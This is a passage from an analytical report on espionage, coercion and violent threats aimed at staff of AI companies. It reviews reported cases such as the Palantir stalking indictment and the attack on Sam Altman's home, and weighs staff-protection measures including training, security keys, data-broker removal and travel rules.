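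China denies the allegation. On November 9 its Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called it "unsubstantiated" and a smear, according to Outlook India's *China Rejects Jensen Huang ‘Chinese Spy’ Allegations, Calls Claims A Smear*. Reuters could not reach Alice Huang for comment. Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation and said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. Jensen Huang resigned, and the board reinstated him later in November at President Trump's urging.

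On November 24, US intelligence officials told congressional staff that they had no evidence that Chinese intelligence had directed Alice Huang to spy on Jensen Huang, and that the relationship may simply have been romantic, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *No Evidence China Orchestrated Jensen Huang’s Affair, Officials Brief Congress*. They also said that China's Ministry of State Security had approached her for information, which Chinese law compels people to provide, and that she was in contact with the ministry during the affair. They had no indication that she had given it significant intelligence.

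US officials disagree about whether this makes her a spy. Some told the Journal that passing any information to China makes a person a spy, whatever the reason. Others called her links circumstantial, because Chinese business leaders often have to stay in touch with the security services. According to ABP Live's *China Did Not Orchestrate Jensen Huang Affair For Spying*, the New York Times reported that the staff did not see some of the most sensitive material and that officials had not ruled out that she passed intelligence after the relationship began. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026) reports an FBI assessment that US intelligence does not show her to be an officer or asset of Chinese intelligence. Xinhua is China's state news agency, so its account needs confirmation from another source.

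Jensen Huang responded in a written statement on December 1. "I did not believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset or a spy," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says he didn’t know Alice Huang was a spy*. He added that he did not believe he had ever given her sensitive or confidential information. He repeated both points publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. He also told the senators he had not reported the relationship to Nvidia's board or the government, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Asked whether the relationship had raised any red flags, he replied, "No red flags," but accepted that he should have been more careful.

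No public source shows that any Nvidia secret passed to China through the relationship. The Justice Department is separately investigating whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia's chips to China. Huang testified that the company had found no proof of this. Evidence of smuggled chips would not show that he had revealed anything.

The briefers' account still matters for protecting key personnel because it describes contact between an intelligence service and someone who already had a personal relationship with an executive. A service that can make such contact doesn't need to plant a seducer. Checking a new partner for a false identity wouldn't reveal the contact, since the partner may be who she says she is. She also may not have chosen to be in contact with the service.

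The usual remedy is disclosure, which does not require the employee to decide whether a partner is a spy. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a government-relations job at Nvidia in China, which she did not get. A romantic relationship with an executive of a large customer is a conflict of interest even if no intelligence service is involved, and a board can treat it as one.

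The government could also have warned him. Huang wrote that he never received a "defensive intelligence briefing" about her, which is a warning officials give to someone they think a foreign service may be targeting. Yet the Journal reports that in the spring National Security Adviser Marco Rubio oversaw the drafting of a classified memo about the relationship, and that Trump heard about the concerns at least twice. In early November, Nvidia had said it was confident that US authorities would alert it to anyone they considered a threat. If Huang's statement is accurate, that confidence was misplaced. Officials may have had reasons to stay silent, such as protecting a source or an investigation, but companies can't rely on being warned.

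### Whether honey traps are becoming more common

The most specific evidence of an increase is a single estimate in the Times investigation that included the gym story. According to IANS, someone on Google's security team told the newspaper that suspected cases had almost doubled in a year. Key4biz adds that many of the attempts involved staff in Google's AI division.

The estimate is reasonable evidence that Google's security team is handling more suspected cases, because the person who gave it sees reports that outsiders don't. It is much weaker evidence that adversaries are making more approaches. Neither article gives the number of cases, which matters because an increase from four to eight could be chance, but an increase from 100 to 200 would be hard to dismiss. The estimate also covers only one company, and an employee's recollection may be less accurate than a count.

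More reporting could also increase the number of known cases. If spies approach 100 employees each year and training raises the number who tell the security team from ten to 20, known cases double although the number of approaches hasn't changed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all gave staff advice about espionage in 2026, which may have increased reporting. Leading AI companies have also hired thousands of people, which would raise the number of incidents even if each employee's risk stayed the same.

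Another difficulty is that the cases are only suspected, and employees will report more innocent strangers as they worry more about spies. But the true number could also be higher than Google's count, because nobody reports a honey trap that works without the target noticing. The estimate can't show whether these unnoticed successes are rising or falling.

Reports and incidents at US defense contractors moved in opposite directions in the latest annual count. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees companies that handle classified information, received more than 22,000 suspicious contact reports, down from about 32,000. Over the same period, incidents in which it identified a foreign attempt to get sensitive information or technology rose from more than 2,700 to about 2,900. Someone who looked only at the reports would have concluded that the threat had fallen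 by almost a third. These figures cover every method of approach and are not specific to AI companies, so they don't confirm or refute Google's estimate.

Earlier claims of a surge rest on even less evidence. In October 2025 the Times of London reported that China and Russia were increasingly using "sex warfare" against American technology workers. According to TechSpot's retelling, *Seduction is the new spyware*, the evidence came from consultants and former officials. James Mulvenon, of Pamir Consulting, described many LinkedIn requests from young Chinese women and two women who had tried to enter a conference uninvited. A former counterintelligence officer called lifelong romantic operations "so prevalent" but gave no figure. They may well have seen real operations, but their anecdotes can't establish a trend.

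A useful measurement would need the number of reports each year, the number of employees, and the share of cases that investigators later confirmed using a consistent standard. Neither Google's estimate nor the earlier claims include these figures, so they are a poor basis for drastic rules such as not sending single men to conferences abroad, which some companies have discussed. That rule would also overlook the risk of married employees having affairs. A security team that looked mainly for attractive young Chinese women would treat many innocent people as suspects and miss recruiters such as the parent at the playground.

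## Coercion, extortion and physical threats

An engineer who turns down a stranger's money and friendship may still help an adversary who frightens her enough. Coercion means forcing someone to act by threatening to harm them or someone they care about. Extortion means demanding money, information or access and threatening harm or exposure if the victim refuses. An adversary who threatens an AI engineer would probably be doing both, since he would be trying to get access.

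There is no publicly known case of an adversary coercing an employee of a leading AI company into giving up its secrets. But AI staff have faced violent threats, and US prosecutors have charged a Russian man with stalking employees of a Silicon Valley defense-technology company. Beyond that, we have to infer what coercion would look like at an AI company from cases involving spies, exiles and bank staff.

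### From a threat to a coerced insider

Suppose an engineer who maintains the storage for her company's model weights is having an affair, and an adversary has copied messages about it from her personal email. He sends her a few as proof, threatens to send the rest to her husband and her employer if she talks to anyone, and gives her one day to reply. Then he asks for something minor, such as the names of the people who approve access to the storage system.

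He uses the messages as leverage, and isolates her by setting a deadline and ordering her to keep quiet. A friend, a lawyer or a security officer would probably tell her not to comply. They could also help her judge whether he can carry out his threat, which is hard to do alone and in a panic.

The blackmailer keeps the first demand small so that giving in looks like the employee's easiest way out. He learns from her answer whether she will obey and whether she has the access he thinks she has. Once she has sent the names he asked for, he can also threaten to tell the company that she leaked internal information to him, and the next day he asks for a password.

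Each time she complies, reporting him becomes harder, because she would have to admit to a security breach as well as the affair. Complying at most delays exposure, because he still has the messages and can copy them.

The employee in RAND's example, who copies a file as what seems a harmless favor, enters the same trap unknowingly. The engineer knows from the first message that she is dealing with an enemy, which gives her a reason to report him that a bribed employee lacks. She will weigh that reason against how she expects her employer to respond. If the company is known for firing people who admit to embarrassing things, the blackmailer's threat becomes more believable.

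Some adversaries don't need all of these steps. For example, someone holding an employee's family at gunpoint can make the large demand the same night.

### Five kinds of leverage

Whether an employee can end a threat by reporting it depends on who controls the threatened harm. A company can decide not to punish an employee for a secret, but it can't stop a foreign police force from arresting her brother.

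| Leverage | What the adversary threatens | Does telling the employer remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A damaging secret | To tell the employer, family, the public or the police | Largely, if the employee mainly feared the employer's reaction |
| Debt | To demand repayment, harm the borrower or reveal the debt | Partly: the employer now knows, but the employee still owes the money |
| Immigration or legal status | To report a violation, or to withhold a passport or other documents | Partly: a lawyer can test the threat, but governments make the decision |
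| Relatives within a foreign state's reach | To question, arrest or harass them, or cost them their jobs | No |
| Violence | To attack the employee or someone close to them | No, but it can bring in guards and police |

A blackmailer loses most of the leverage from **a damaging secret** once the people whose reaction the employee fears already know it. If the engineer tells her employer about an affair, the employer can assure her that it is no reason to fire her. The blackmailer can then threaten only to tell her husband, though that may still frighten her. If the secret is a crime, the company may be unable to promise silence. An adversary can also invent a secret, for instance by using AI to make fake intimate images, and the employee can report these without having to confess anything.

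Randy Watt, the president of a consulting firm that assesses security threats, told the Wall Street Journal that people who spy on AI companies may also be looking for personal secrets to use for blackmail, according to Mint. He spoke after the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI employee whom prosecutors accuse of trying to record audio with a device hidden behind a conference-room television. Such a device could record gossip as well as research. Watt did not cite a case of blackmail, and his firm sells protection against such threats. Prosecutors charged Alfozan only with violating a federal recording law, and his attorney called the allegations "wholly out of character."

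**Debt** often leads to bribery instead of coercion, because someone who needs money is more likely to accept a bribe. It becomes coercion when a lender, or someone who has learned about the debt, threatens the borrower. Telling the employer ends the fear of being found out. The company can also help with the debt by lending the employee money or paying for debt advice. That may not stop an illegal lender who has realized that the borrower's password is worth far more than the loan. High salaries make this kind of leverage less common among AI engineers, but they don't protect someone who gambles or has borrowed heavily against company shares.

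**Immigration status** is difficult leverage to counter because the employee also fears her employer's reaction. A worker on an H-1B, the usual US visa for skilled foreign staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. An adversary who threatens to report a mistake in an old visa application therefore threatens both her job and her right to stay in the US, and she may not want to tell the company that sponsors her. If she does tell the company, an immigration lawyer can often work out whether the mistake matters. The company can do much less if her home country's government refuses to renew her passport unless she cooperates.

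**Relatives abroad** are still within the foreign government's reach after the employee reports the threat. Reporting can even increase the danger if that government finds out. Reporting still helps the company, which can then reduce the employee's access so that she can truthfully say she is unable to do what the adversary asks, and put her in touch with officials who know how that government behaves. Neither step guarantees her family's safety. She may reasonably decide that her employer has little to offer her, and a company that promises to solve the problem will lose her trust.

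**Violence** may come from someone local police can reach, unlike a threat to relatives abroad. If someone reports the danger in time, guards, a temporary move and an arrest can all reduce it. Kidnappings of cryptocurrency executives have shown that violence also requires very little preparation.

An adversary can combine coercion, extortion and physical threats, so a company that has treated an employee generously over a secret should still ask whether the adversary has threatened anyone else.

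### Anthropic's warning about pressure on staff

When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in the fall of 2026, it warned investors that outsiders could pressure employees to share sensitive data. The warning appeared in its filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The filing names state-backed actors and competitors as possible sources of this pressure and says that it could come after people join the company, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

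This statement is useful because Anthropic knows its own security incidents, but it does not report that one occurred. Companies that go public routinely disclose long lists of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News, and they can be sued for leaving out a risk that later materializes. Anthropic's list takes up nearly a third of a 335-page document.

In the published extracts, Anthropic wrote of job applicants with false identities that "we have been and expect that we will continue to be targeted." Both news accounts describe pressure on employees as something that could happen. This difference suggests that Anthropic has experience of fake applicants and considers coercion plausible. Someone may already have tried coercion, though, since a company might keep such a case quiet to protect the employee.

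### The Palantir case

In November 2026 a federal grand jury indicted Igor D'iu, a Russian national, on charges of acting as an agent of the Russian government, interstate stalking and identity document fraud. Prosecutors described his target only as a Silicon Valley technology and defense company. Two people familiar with the matter identified it as Palantir, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent*. Palantir sells data-analysis and AI software to armed forces, including Ukraine's. Its staff have the kind of government access that some AI company employees now have, though Palantir doesn't build frontier models.

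CBS News' *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm* sets out the allegations. Unidentified people recruited D'iu through Telegram, told him he was working for "the Motherland," and sent him money, equipment and instructions. He crossed into the United States from Mexico in July. In a coffee shop near the company's Palo Alto office, he photographed employees' laptop screens. His handlers also told him to place his own computer at certain spots near the company so they could connect to it remotely and try to collect information from employees nearby.

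He also searched online for employees' home addresses, including a senior executive's. On September 3 he followed a company employee for nearly 30 miles as she drove from Palo Alto toward San Francisco. She took back roads, made irregular turns and pulled into a grocery store parking lot, but he ran a red light and made illegal turns to stay behind her. She called 911, and the dispatcher told her to drive to a police station.

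Her call alerted the police to D'iu but did not stop him. After officers in Palo Alto contacted him, prosecutors say, he changed his car and phone number, went to Reno on his handlers' orders, and later returned to Northern California to continue. When police questioned him about the chase, he said that he had found the woman attractive and wanted to ask her out, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Reveals Chilling Alleged Russian Spy Plot Targeting Palantir Staff*. A local officer who heard only that explanation might have treated the incident as ordinary harassment. Connecting it to espionage required knowing that the company was a likely target and that D'iu had followed two of its employees on consecutive days.

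The FBI later found about $18,000 in cash, a forged US passport and ten handwritten addresses. At least five of the addresses were linked to employees' homes, according to The Straits Times. The notebook also held employee profiles that reportedly listed relatives, education, work history, and perceived strengths and weaknesses.

Those profiles are the part of the case most relevant to coercion. Someone who planned to threaten an engineer, or to recruit one with money or friendship, would want to know about the engineer's relatives and weaknesses, while someone who only wanted to photograph screens would not need to. The published allegations do not include D'iu threatening an employee to get access. Craig Missakian, the top federal prosecutor in San Francisco, said the operation was meant to "target and harass" staff because of their employer's help to Ukraine, so frightening them may have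 been a goal in itself.

D'iu is in custody, and no court has tested the allegations. One of Reuters' sources said the attempted breach failed. CBS reported a maximum sentence of 16 years, while Reuters reported 21.

### Attacks and threats against AI companies

The most serious attack on an AI executive's home came from someone who prosecutors say wanted to stop AI rather than steal it. At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, setting an outside gate on fire. FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*, which draws on the FBI's criminal complaint, reports that the suspect then went to OpenAI's headquarters, three miles away, where he allegedly smashed glass doors with a chair and told security that he meant to "burn it down and kill anyone inside." Police recovered kerosene,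 lighters and a document that opposed AI and threatened Altman.

The attack injured no one. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with trying to murder Altman and a security guard at the house, according to WOKV's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* (2026). He also faces federal charges over the device and the damage. In May he pleaded not guilty to the state charges, which carry 19 years to life in prison, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026).

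The two sides disagree about what he intended. An FBI official called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious." His public defender called it a "property crime, at best," committed during a mental health crisis, and accused prosecutors of trying to please a billionaire. The judge granted the defender's request for a mental health evaluation. Officials have not said whether Altman was at home.

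*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Moreno-Gama checked into a San Francisco hotel four days before the attack, which is some evidence of planning. In June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the hotel to request a late checkout for him, and were considering whether she had helped him. The phone call alone is weak evidence of a conspiracy. On July 8 a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In California, a judge decides at this hearing whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

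Other threats have reached people who are much less famous than Altman. The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* describes several from San Francisco police records:

- On April 15, a man followed an employee through the door of Anthropic's lobby, showed a guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it, and said that the executive was "going to be killed." He claimed that he had come to warn someone. The incident ended without violence or an arrest, according to The Wall Street Journal.
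- The same month, a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted a threat to skin employees' children, as punishment for what he called the theft of his work. Police classed it as a terroristic threat but made no arrest. The man said that he did not actually want to hurt anyone.
- In June, an Oklahoma man who wanted a refund wrote that he would come to Anthropic's office with his pistol. The company reported him to the police.

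The Oklahoma threat meets the definition of extortion because the man demanded money and threatened violence, but he wanted a refund of his own payment and a conversation with a person. None of these people is reported to have asked an employee for model weights, a password or a research secret. The incidents are good evidence that strangers threaten AI staff and sometimes reach their doors, but they provide almost no evidence that anyone uses threats to gain access to the companies' systems.

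On November 24, 2026, a South Korean man told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that he would blow up the company's headquarters and send explosives as cargo. Anthropic passed the messages to the FBI, which asked the South Korean police for help, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*. Officers searched his apartment on December 2 and found no explosives. He told them that Claude's answers had frustrated him and that he had been joking.

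Liferaft, a company that scans social media and the dark web for threats, counted a sevenfold rise in online threats against AI chiefs and data centers between late February and May 2026, then a partial fall in June. Liferaft sells this monitoring, and the Journal's article does not give the underlying counts. The count also includes threats against data centers, which are weak evidence of danger to engineers. The police records are better evidence because each describes a specific incident, but they cover only reported threats in one city.

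### How often spies turn out to have been coerced

The longest public record of why Americans spy comes from the Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). Katherine Herbig's study for the center, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), covers 209 people and sorts their motives into categories such as money, divided loyalties, resentment and coercion. Only a small minority were coerced, far fewer than spied for money or out of divided loyalties.

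The study can include only spies who became known, so it may undercount coercion. A coerced insider who complies once, out of fear, may leave fewer traces than someone who sells documents for ten years and spends the money. Suppose there were 100 willing spies and 20 coerced ones, and investigators caught half of the willing spies but only one in ten of the coerced. They would know of 50 willing spies and two coerced ones. Coercion would then account for about 4% of known cases but about 17% of all cases.

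Those numbers are invented, and the bias could also run the other way. Unlike willing spies, coerced insiders have a reason to confess, because they want the threat to end. People who are caught also have a reason to claim they were coerced, since it makes them look less guilty. The study supports the claim that coercion is uncommon among known American spies, but it can't measure how many coerced insiders remain unknown.

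The result may also not apply to AI companies. Most people with access to US government secrets have gone through a security clearance, which involves checks for debts, hidden misconduct and close relatives in hostile countries. If this screening works, it removes many of the people an adversary could most easily coerce. AI companies have mostly hired without such screening, and they recruit worldwide. Coercion could be more common among their staff than among cleared Americans, but nobody has published figures to confirm this.

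### Pressure through relatives abroad

Of the kinds of leverage over staff, many security officials worry most about a foreign government's power over an employee's family. Large numbers of AI staff could be exposed to it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's best AI talent, according to Mint.

Some governments pressure people through their relatives. In 2017, people working for China brought a former Chinese official's elderly father from China to the United States to press the official, who lived in New Jersey, to return home, where he faced prosecution. They also watched the official's family and left a threatening note at his house. A federal jury in Brooklyn convicted three men in June 2023 for their parts in the scheme.

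The best-known data on transnational repression, in which governments pursue their critics abroad, come from the US nonprofit Freedom House. In 2021 it reported that 31 governments had carried out 608 physical incidents since 2014, such as killings, abductions, assaults and unlawful deportations. China was responsible for more than any other country.

Freedom House's total covers only direct physical acts against people abroad, so it doesn't measure the risk to an AI engineer's parents. It leaves out threats against relatives at home, which Freedom House considers much more common but which are hard to verify. Families that give in to such threats have good reason to keep quiet. Most of the recorded victims were exiles, activists, journalists or members of persecuted minorities, whom governments wanted to silence or bring home. Obtaining a company's secrets is a different aim, but a government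 that can send police to a dissident's parents could use the same method against an engineer's family.

There is less evidence that governments use families to obtain secrets. RAND cites an accusation that Russia threatened to kill the relatives of Ukrainian intelligence officers. In no public case has a government threatened an AI researcher's family to get model weights or research. The data show that several governments are willing to coerce people through their families, but they aren't enough to estimate how many AI staff face this.

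Having family in China doesn't justify treating an employee as a likely spy. It makes a threat possible, but it isn't evidence that anyone has made one or that the employee would give in. An employee is also less likely to report a threat against her family if she expects her colleagues to suspect her for having relatives there.

### Tiger kidnapping

Bank robbers have used threats against families to get past security systems they could not break. In a tiger kidnapping, criminals seize an employee's relatives and force the employee to open a vault or hand over cash. The crime is named after the way a tiger stalks its prey, because the gang usually watches the employee first to learn their address, routine and family members.

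On the night of December 19, 2004, armed men dressed as police officers came to the homes of two employees of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. They held one man's family at home and took the other man's wife to an unknown place. The next day both employees went to work as usual at the bank's Belfast headquarters, on the gang's orders. That evening one of them carried about £1 million out in a sports bag, apparently as a test. The two employees then helped load crates of cash into a van, and the gang escaped with £26.5 million.

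The bank's defenses depended on employees trying to keep thieves out. That night, two honest employees used their own keys and knowledge to help the thieves get in, while appearing to their colleagues to be doing their jobs. Here too, the gang made a small demand first, though only hours before the larger one. Once the sports bag had left the building without raising an alarm, the gang knew that the larger theft could work.

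Prosecutors later accused one of the employees of helping to plan the robbery, and a court cleared him in 2008 after the case collapsed. Investigators find it hard to tell a coerced insider from a willing one who has arranged an alibi. An employee who knows this may hesitate to come forward even after the danger has passed.

The Northern Bank responded by withdrawing its banknotes and issuing new ones in different colors. This made much of the stolen money hard to spend, although the gang had also taken notes from other banks. Cash businesses also use time-delay locks, which an employee can't open early even under threat. These locks give a gang less reason to take hostages if it knows about them beforehand.

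In the Republic of Ireland, banks and police agreed on procedures under which staff should alert the police before any money leaves the building. In February 2009, a gang held a Bank of Ireland employee's girlfriend and members of her family hostage and made him take about €7.6 million from a Dublin branch. The justice minister complained afterwards that the police had not heard about it until the money was gone. The weakness of such a procedure is that a terrified employee has to risk a relative's life on the judgment of strangers. It is more likely to work if a colleague whose family is safe can raise the alarm.

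AI companies, like banks, give a few employees access to something extremely valuable. Model weights can be harder to steal than cash, because the files are large enough that a company may notice and block the copying. But once weights are stolen, the company can't recover from the loss the way a bank can by replacing its cash. It can cancel a password taken from a kidnapped employee if it learns about the kidnapping soon enough.

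## Company programs for protecting staff

Staff-protection programs try to make employees harder to find, deceive and threaten. They also encourage employees to ask for help while the company can still give it, because a company can do little about a threat it doesn't know about. *Secure Innovation*, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's guidance for technology startups, recommends several of the measures below. Companies have borrowed the others mostly from executive protection.

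| Part of the program | Threat it mainly answers | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who needs protection | Adversaries who choose targets by their access | Predict whom an angry stranger will choose |
| Training | Elicitation, recruitment and honey traps | Persuade someone who is sure that a relationship is genuine |
| An internal reporting line | Recruitment and blackmail | Reach an employee who fears the people who run it |
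| Secured personal devices and accounts | Phishing and the theft of private secrets | Protect what the owner gives away |
| Removal of home addresses | Stalking, attacks and kidnapping | Stop someone who follows an employee home |
| Travel rules | Approaches and device searches away from home | Prevent an approach at the local playground |
| Physical protection | Violence | Stop a friendship or an affair |
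| Help for families | Threats against relatives | Protect relatives from their own government |

### What Gladstone AI found in 2024

In 2024, AI laboratories had a reputation for carelessness. That June, The Washington Times (2024) reported on an investigation by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies and had met with insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other laboratories. Gladstone said that staff took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. One insider described a security official who was unconcerned about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the laboratory's work had appeared. This does not rule out theft, since a thief might not publish stolen work.

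Gladstone declined to say which laboratories had these problems, to protect its sources, so outsiders can't check its claims. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously. That same month, Folha de S.Paulo's *Empresas do Vale do Silício reforçam segurança após casos de espionagem chinesa* (2024) reported that Google and OpenAI had already tightened employee screening.

Five people told reporters that OpenAI employees had raised similar security concerns with the company's leaders since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. NDTV also cites a person familiar with the matter who said that an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security program is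 working.

### Deciding who needs protection

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center advises companies to assess the risk of each role and give the most exposed roles extra training and support. An AI company needs to do this separately for spies and for angry strangers, because spies target people with access, such as the engineer who maintains the storage for the model weights, while angry strangers target people they have heard of, such as the chief executive. A single ranking would probably put the executive first and leave the storage engineer with only basic training.

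US rules require public companies to disclose executive perks worth more than $10,000, but not an engineer's home alarm, so it is hard to tell from public spending figures how companies treat such engineers. The notebook that the FBI says it found on Igor D'iu, with employees' home addresses and personal profiles, suggests that adversaries are interested in employees well beyond the chief executive.

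The finished list of key personnel is itself worth stealing, since it would save a recruiter the work of spotting them.

### Training

Most of the public detail about OpenAI's training seems to come from a single October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, which Mint republished and other outlets summarized. Company leaders warned staff that outsiders might offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafes or try to seduce them. Besides the story of the spy at the playground, trainers tell one about a US diplomat in Russia, according to NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*. After he refused a blonde visitor who brought champagne to his hotel room, the spies sent a redhead and then a young man.

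OpenAI also tells employees to avoid wearing the company's logo in public, use privacy screens on public transport, and wipe whiteboards after meetings in case a cleaner or kitchen worker is working for someone else. These measures are inexpensive, and the Palantir case supports using privacy screens, because prosecutors say that D'iu photographed employees' laptop screens in a coffee shop. The measures also address the habits that Gladstone criticized, although nobody has published evidence that staff follow the instructions.

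Spy recruiters are hard to recognize. In *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), former FBI counterintelligence operative Eric O'Neill lists some warning signs: a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues, and encouragement to keep secrets. Some of these signs also appear in genuine romances, which often move fast and in many cases start in secret.

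The historian Calder Walton doubts that knowing about honey traps is enough to protect a target. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Sex and secrets*, 2026) that a target may know they exist and still believe "that this particular relationship is genuine." He also questions how well honey traps work, since we learn little from the famous cases about the approaches that failed, and an affair may yield gossip but no documents.

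The data on phishing training is better, but discouraging. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho and colleagues followed about 19,500 employees of a California hospital system for eight months. Trained employees fell for simulated phishing emails only about two percentage points less often than untrained ones. This result may not apply to honey traps, which are slower and give the target more time to think, but it is a reason to doubt that an annual session will teach people to recognize one.

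Training may do more good if it requires less judgment from staff. An engineer who has to decide whether a new friend is a spy will often get it wrong. She can more easily follow a rule to mention any new acquaintance who keeps asking about her work. The Google engineer who reported the woman from the gym had only a feeling that something was off, and his company's security team looked into it.

### Personal devices and accounts

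Personal accounts and home computers give an adversary a way around the company's defenses. In 2024, phishing emails to OpenAI staff went to both personal and corporate addresses, and the thieves who broke into LastPass got in through an employee's home computer. A personal mailbox may also contain evidence of an affair, a debt or a medical problem that a blackmailer could use.

A pair of hardware security keys (small devices that hold a passkey) for personal email is probably the most useful thing a company can give its staff. Email comes first because whoever controls it can reset the passwords of most other accounts. Employees should also ask their phone carrier to lock their number, so that a criminal can't move it to another phone and receive their login codes. A separate work laptop would prevent a repeat of the LastPass case, as long as the home computer can't open anything important.

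The best-known evidence for security keys comes from Google. In 2018 it told the security journalist Brian Krebs that it had had no reported or confirmed takeovers of employees' work accounts since it began requiring the keys in early 2017, when it had more than 85,000 staff. Google was describing its own security and announced its own brand of key the same month, but the claim is consistent with how passkeys work. It doesn't cover personal accounts, which an employer can offer to protect but can't force staff to secure.

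The company should also protect employees' privacy when it offers to help secure their personal devices. Software that lets an employer manage a personal phone may also let the employer see things on it, and an employee with a secret will refuse to install it. Security keys don't send the company any information. An employee whose phone may have been hacked is likely to tell more to an outside specialist who owes them confidentiality than to the company's own security team.

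### Home addresses

Data brokers collect and sell personal information, and many will supply a person's home address, phone number and relatives' names for a few dollars. People who mean harm to AI staff look for addresses. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home was carrying a document listing the names and addresses of AI executives and investors, according to federal prosecutors quoted in Lin (2026), *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*.

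Some companies pay services to get these listings removed. Consumer Reports tested seven such services in 2024, and after four months they had removed only about 35% of its volunteers' listings. Volunteers who sent the requests themselves got 70% removed, though only four people tried this. Listings also come back when a broker buys new data, so somebody has to keep checking. Since August 2026, California has required registered brokers to process deletion requests that residents make through a single state website, which should help employees in San Francisco and Silicon Valley. These requests don't erase property records, which is why some wealthy people buy their homes through a trust.

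Removing employees' personal information makes them harder to find. That may be enough to discourage someone acting on an impulse, but an intelligence service will make the extra effort.

### Travel rules

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave their staff advice on guarding against espionage, according to IANS's summary of a New York Times investigation. The advice included avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars. The summary doesn't attribute either recommendation to a particular company.

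The hotel-bar rule makes sense because a traveler who drinks alone has no colleague nearby to notice a strange conversation, and a recruiter can guess where conference attendees are staying. The rule about strangers is harder to follow because researchers go to conferences to meet new people. Under a more realistic version, the company would let staff discuss published work with anyone and ask them to report anybody who keeps pushing for unpublished information.

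Foreign travel adds risk because hostile intelligence services can operate more easily abroad than in the United States. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that Chinese law can compel people and organizations to help the country's intelligence services, and that Russia's security service can covertly monitor communications. The usual precaution is to give travelers a laptop and phone that hold nothing sensitive and to switch off their access to important systems until they return. This also leaves them with less to surrender if someone threatens them.

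The rules should apply in the United States as well as abroad. The woman approached the Google engineer while he was staying at a hotel in New York.

### Keeping single men at home

Some companies have discussed a rule against sending single male employees to conferences abroad. IANS and Key4biz both report this, but they took it from the Times, so they count as one source. Neither names a company or reports that any has adopted the rule.

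The argument for the rule is that honey traps need opportunity, and an unattached man far from home may provide more of it. But being married also gives a blackmailer something to threaten a man with. The rule would remove many people who would never have been approached and miss some at greater risk.

A rule that bars single men from traveling but lets single women travel would also probably be illegal in the United States. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by sex in the terms and privileges of a job. The Supreme Court applied it to a similar rule in *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), holding that a company could not have one hiring policy for mothers of young children and another for fathers.

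A protective motive is a poor defense to a discrimination claim. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court struck down a battery maker's policy that barred fertile women from jobs with lead exposure in order to protect any future children. Since *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), an employee who challenges a transfer as discriminatory has to show only "some harm," which doesn't need to be significant. These cases concerned hiring, factory work and transfers, so applying them to a conference ban is an inference. But a researcher who loses a chance to present his work would have a plausible claim.

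A company could avoid the sex discrimination by barring all single staff from travel, but California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, also forbids discrimination based on marital status.

A single man who knows that his employer considers people like him a weak point also has a reason not to tell the security team about a woman he met at a bar, since he and his friends could lose their next trip. It is fairer to base precautions on employees' access instead of their sex. Companies can send people in pairs, arrange an evening check-in, and switch off access for everyone who travels.

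### Guards, drivers and threat monitoring

Anthropic spent $2.75 million in 2025 to protect its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and $1.29 million to protect its president, Daniela Amodei, according to figures Lin took from the company's IPO filing. The money paid for bodyguards, home security and cars with drivers. Another $97,055 went on private flights for Dario Amodei. In the same filing, Anthropic disclosed that its employees had faced threats to their safety and that people had tried, physically or digitally, to get its confidential information.

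Other companies spend more. Meta paid more than $25 million to protect Mark Zuckerberg in 2025, and Alphabet more than $8.8 million for Sundar Pichai, according to Observer's *How Much Big Tech Companies Spend to Protect Their CEOs* (2026). Palantir's security budget rose 150% to nearly $3 million, according to Entrepreneur's *As Threats Against AI Executives Surge, Tech Giants Are Beefing Up Security*.

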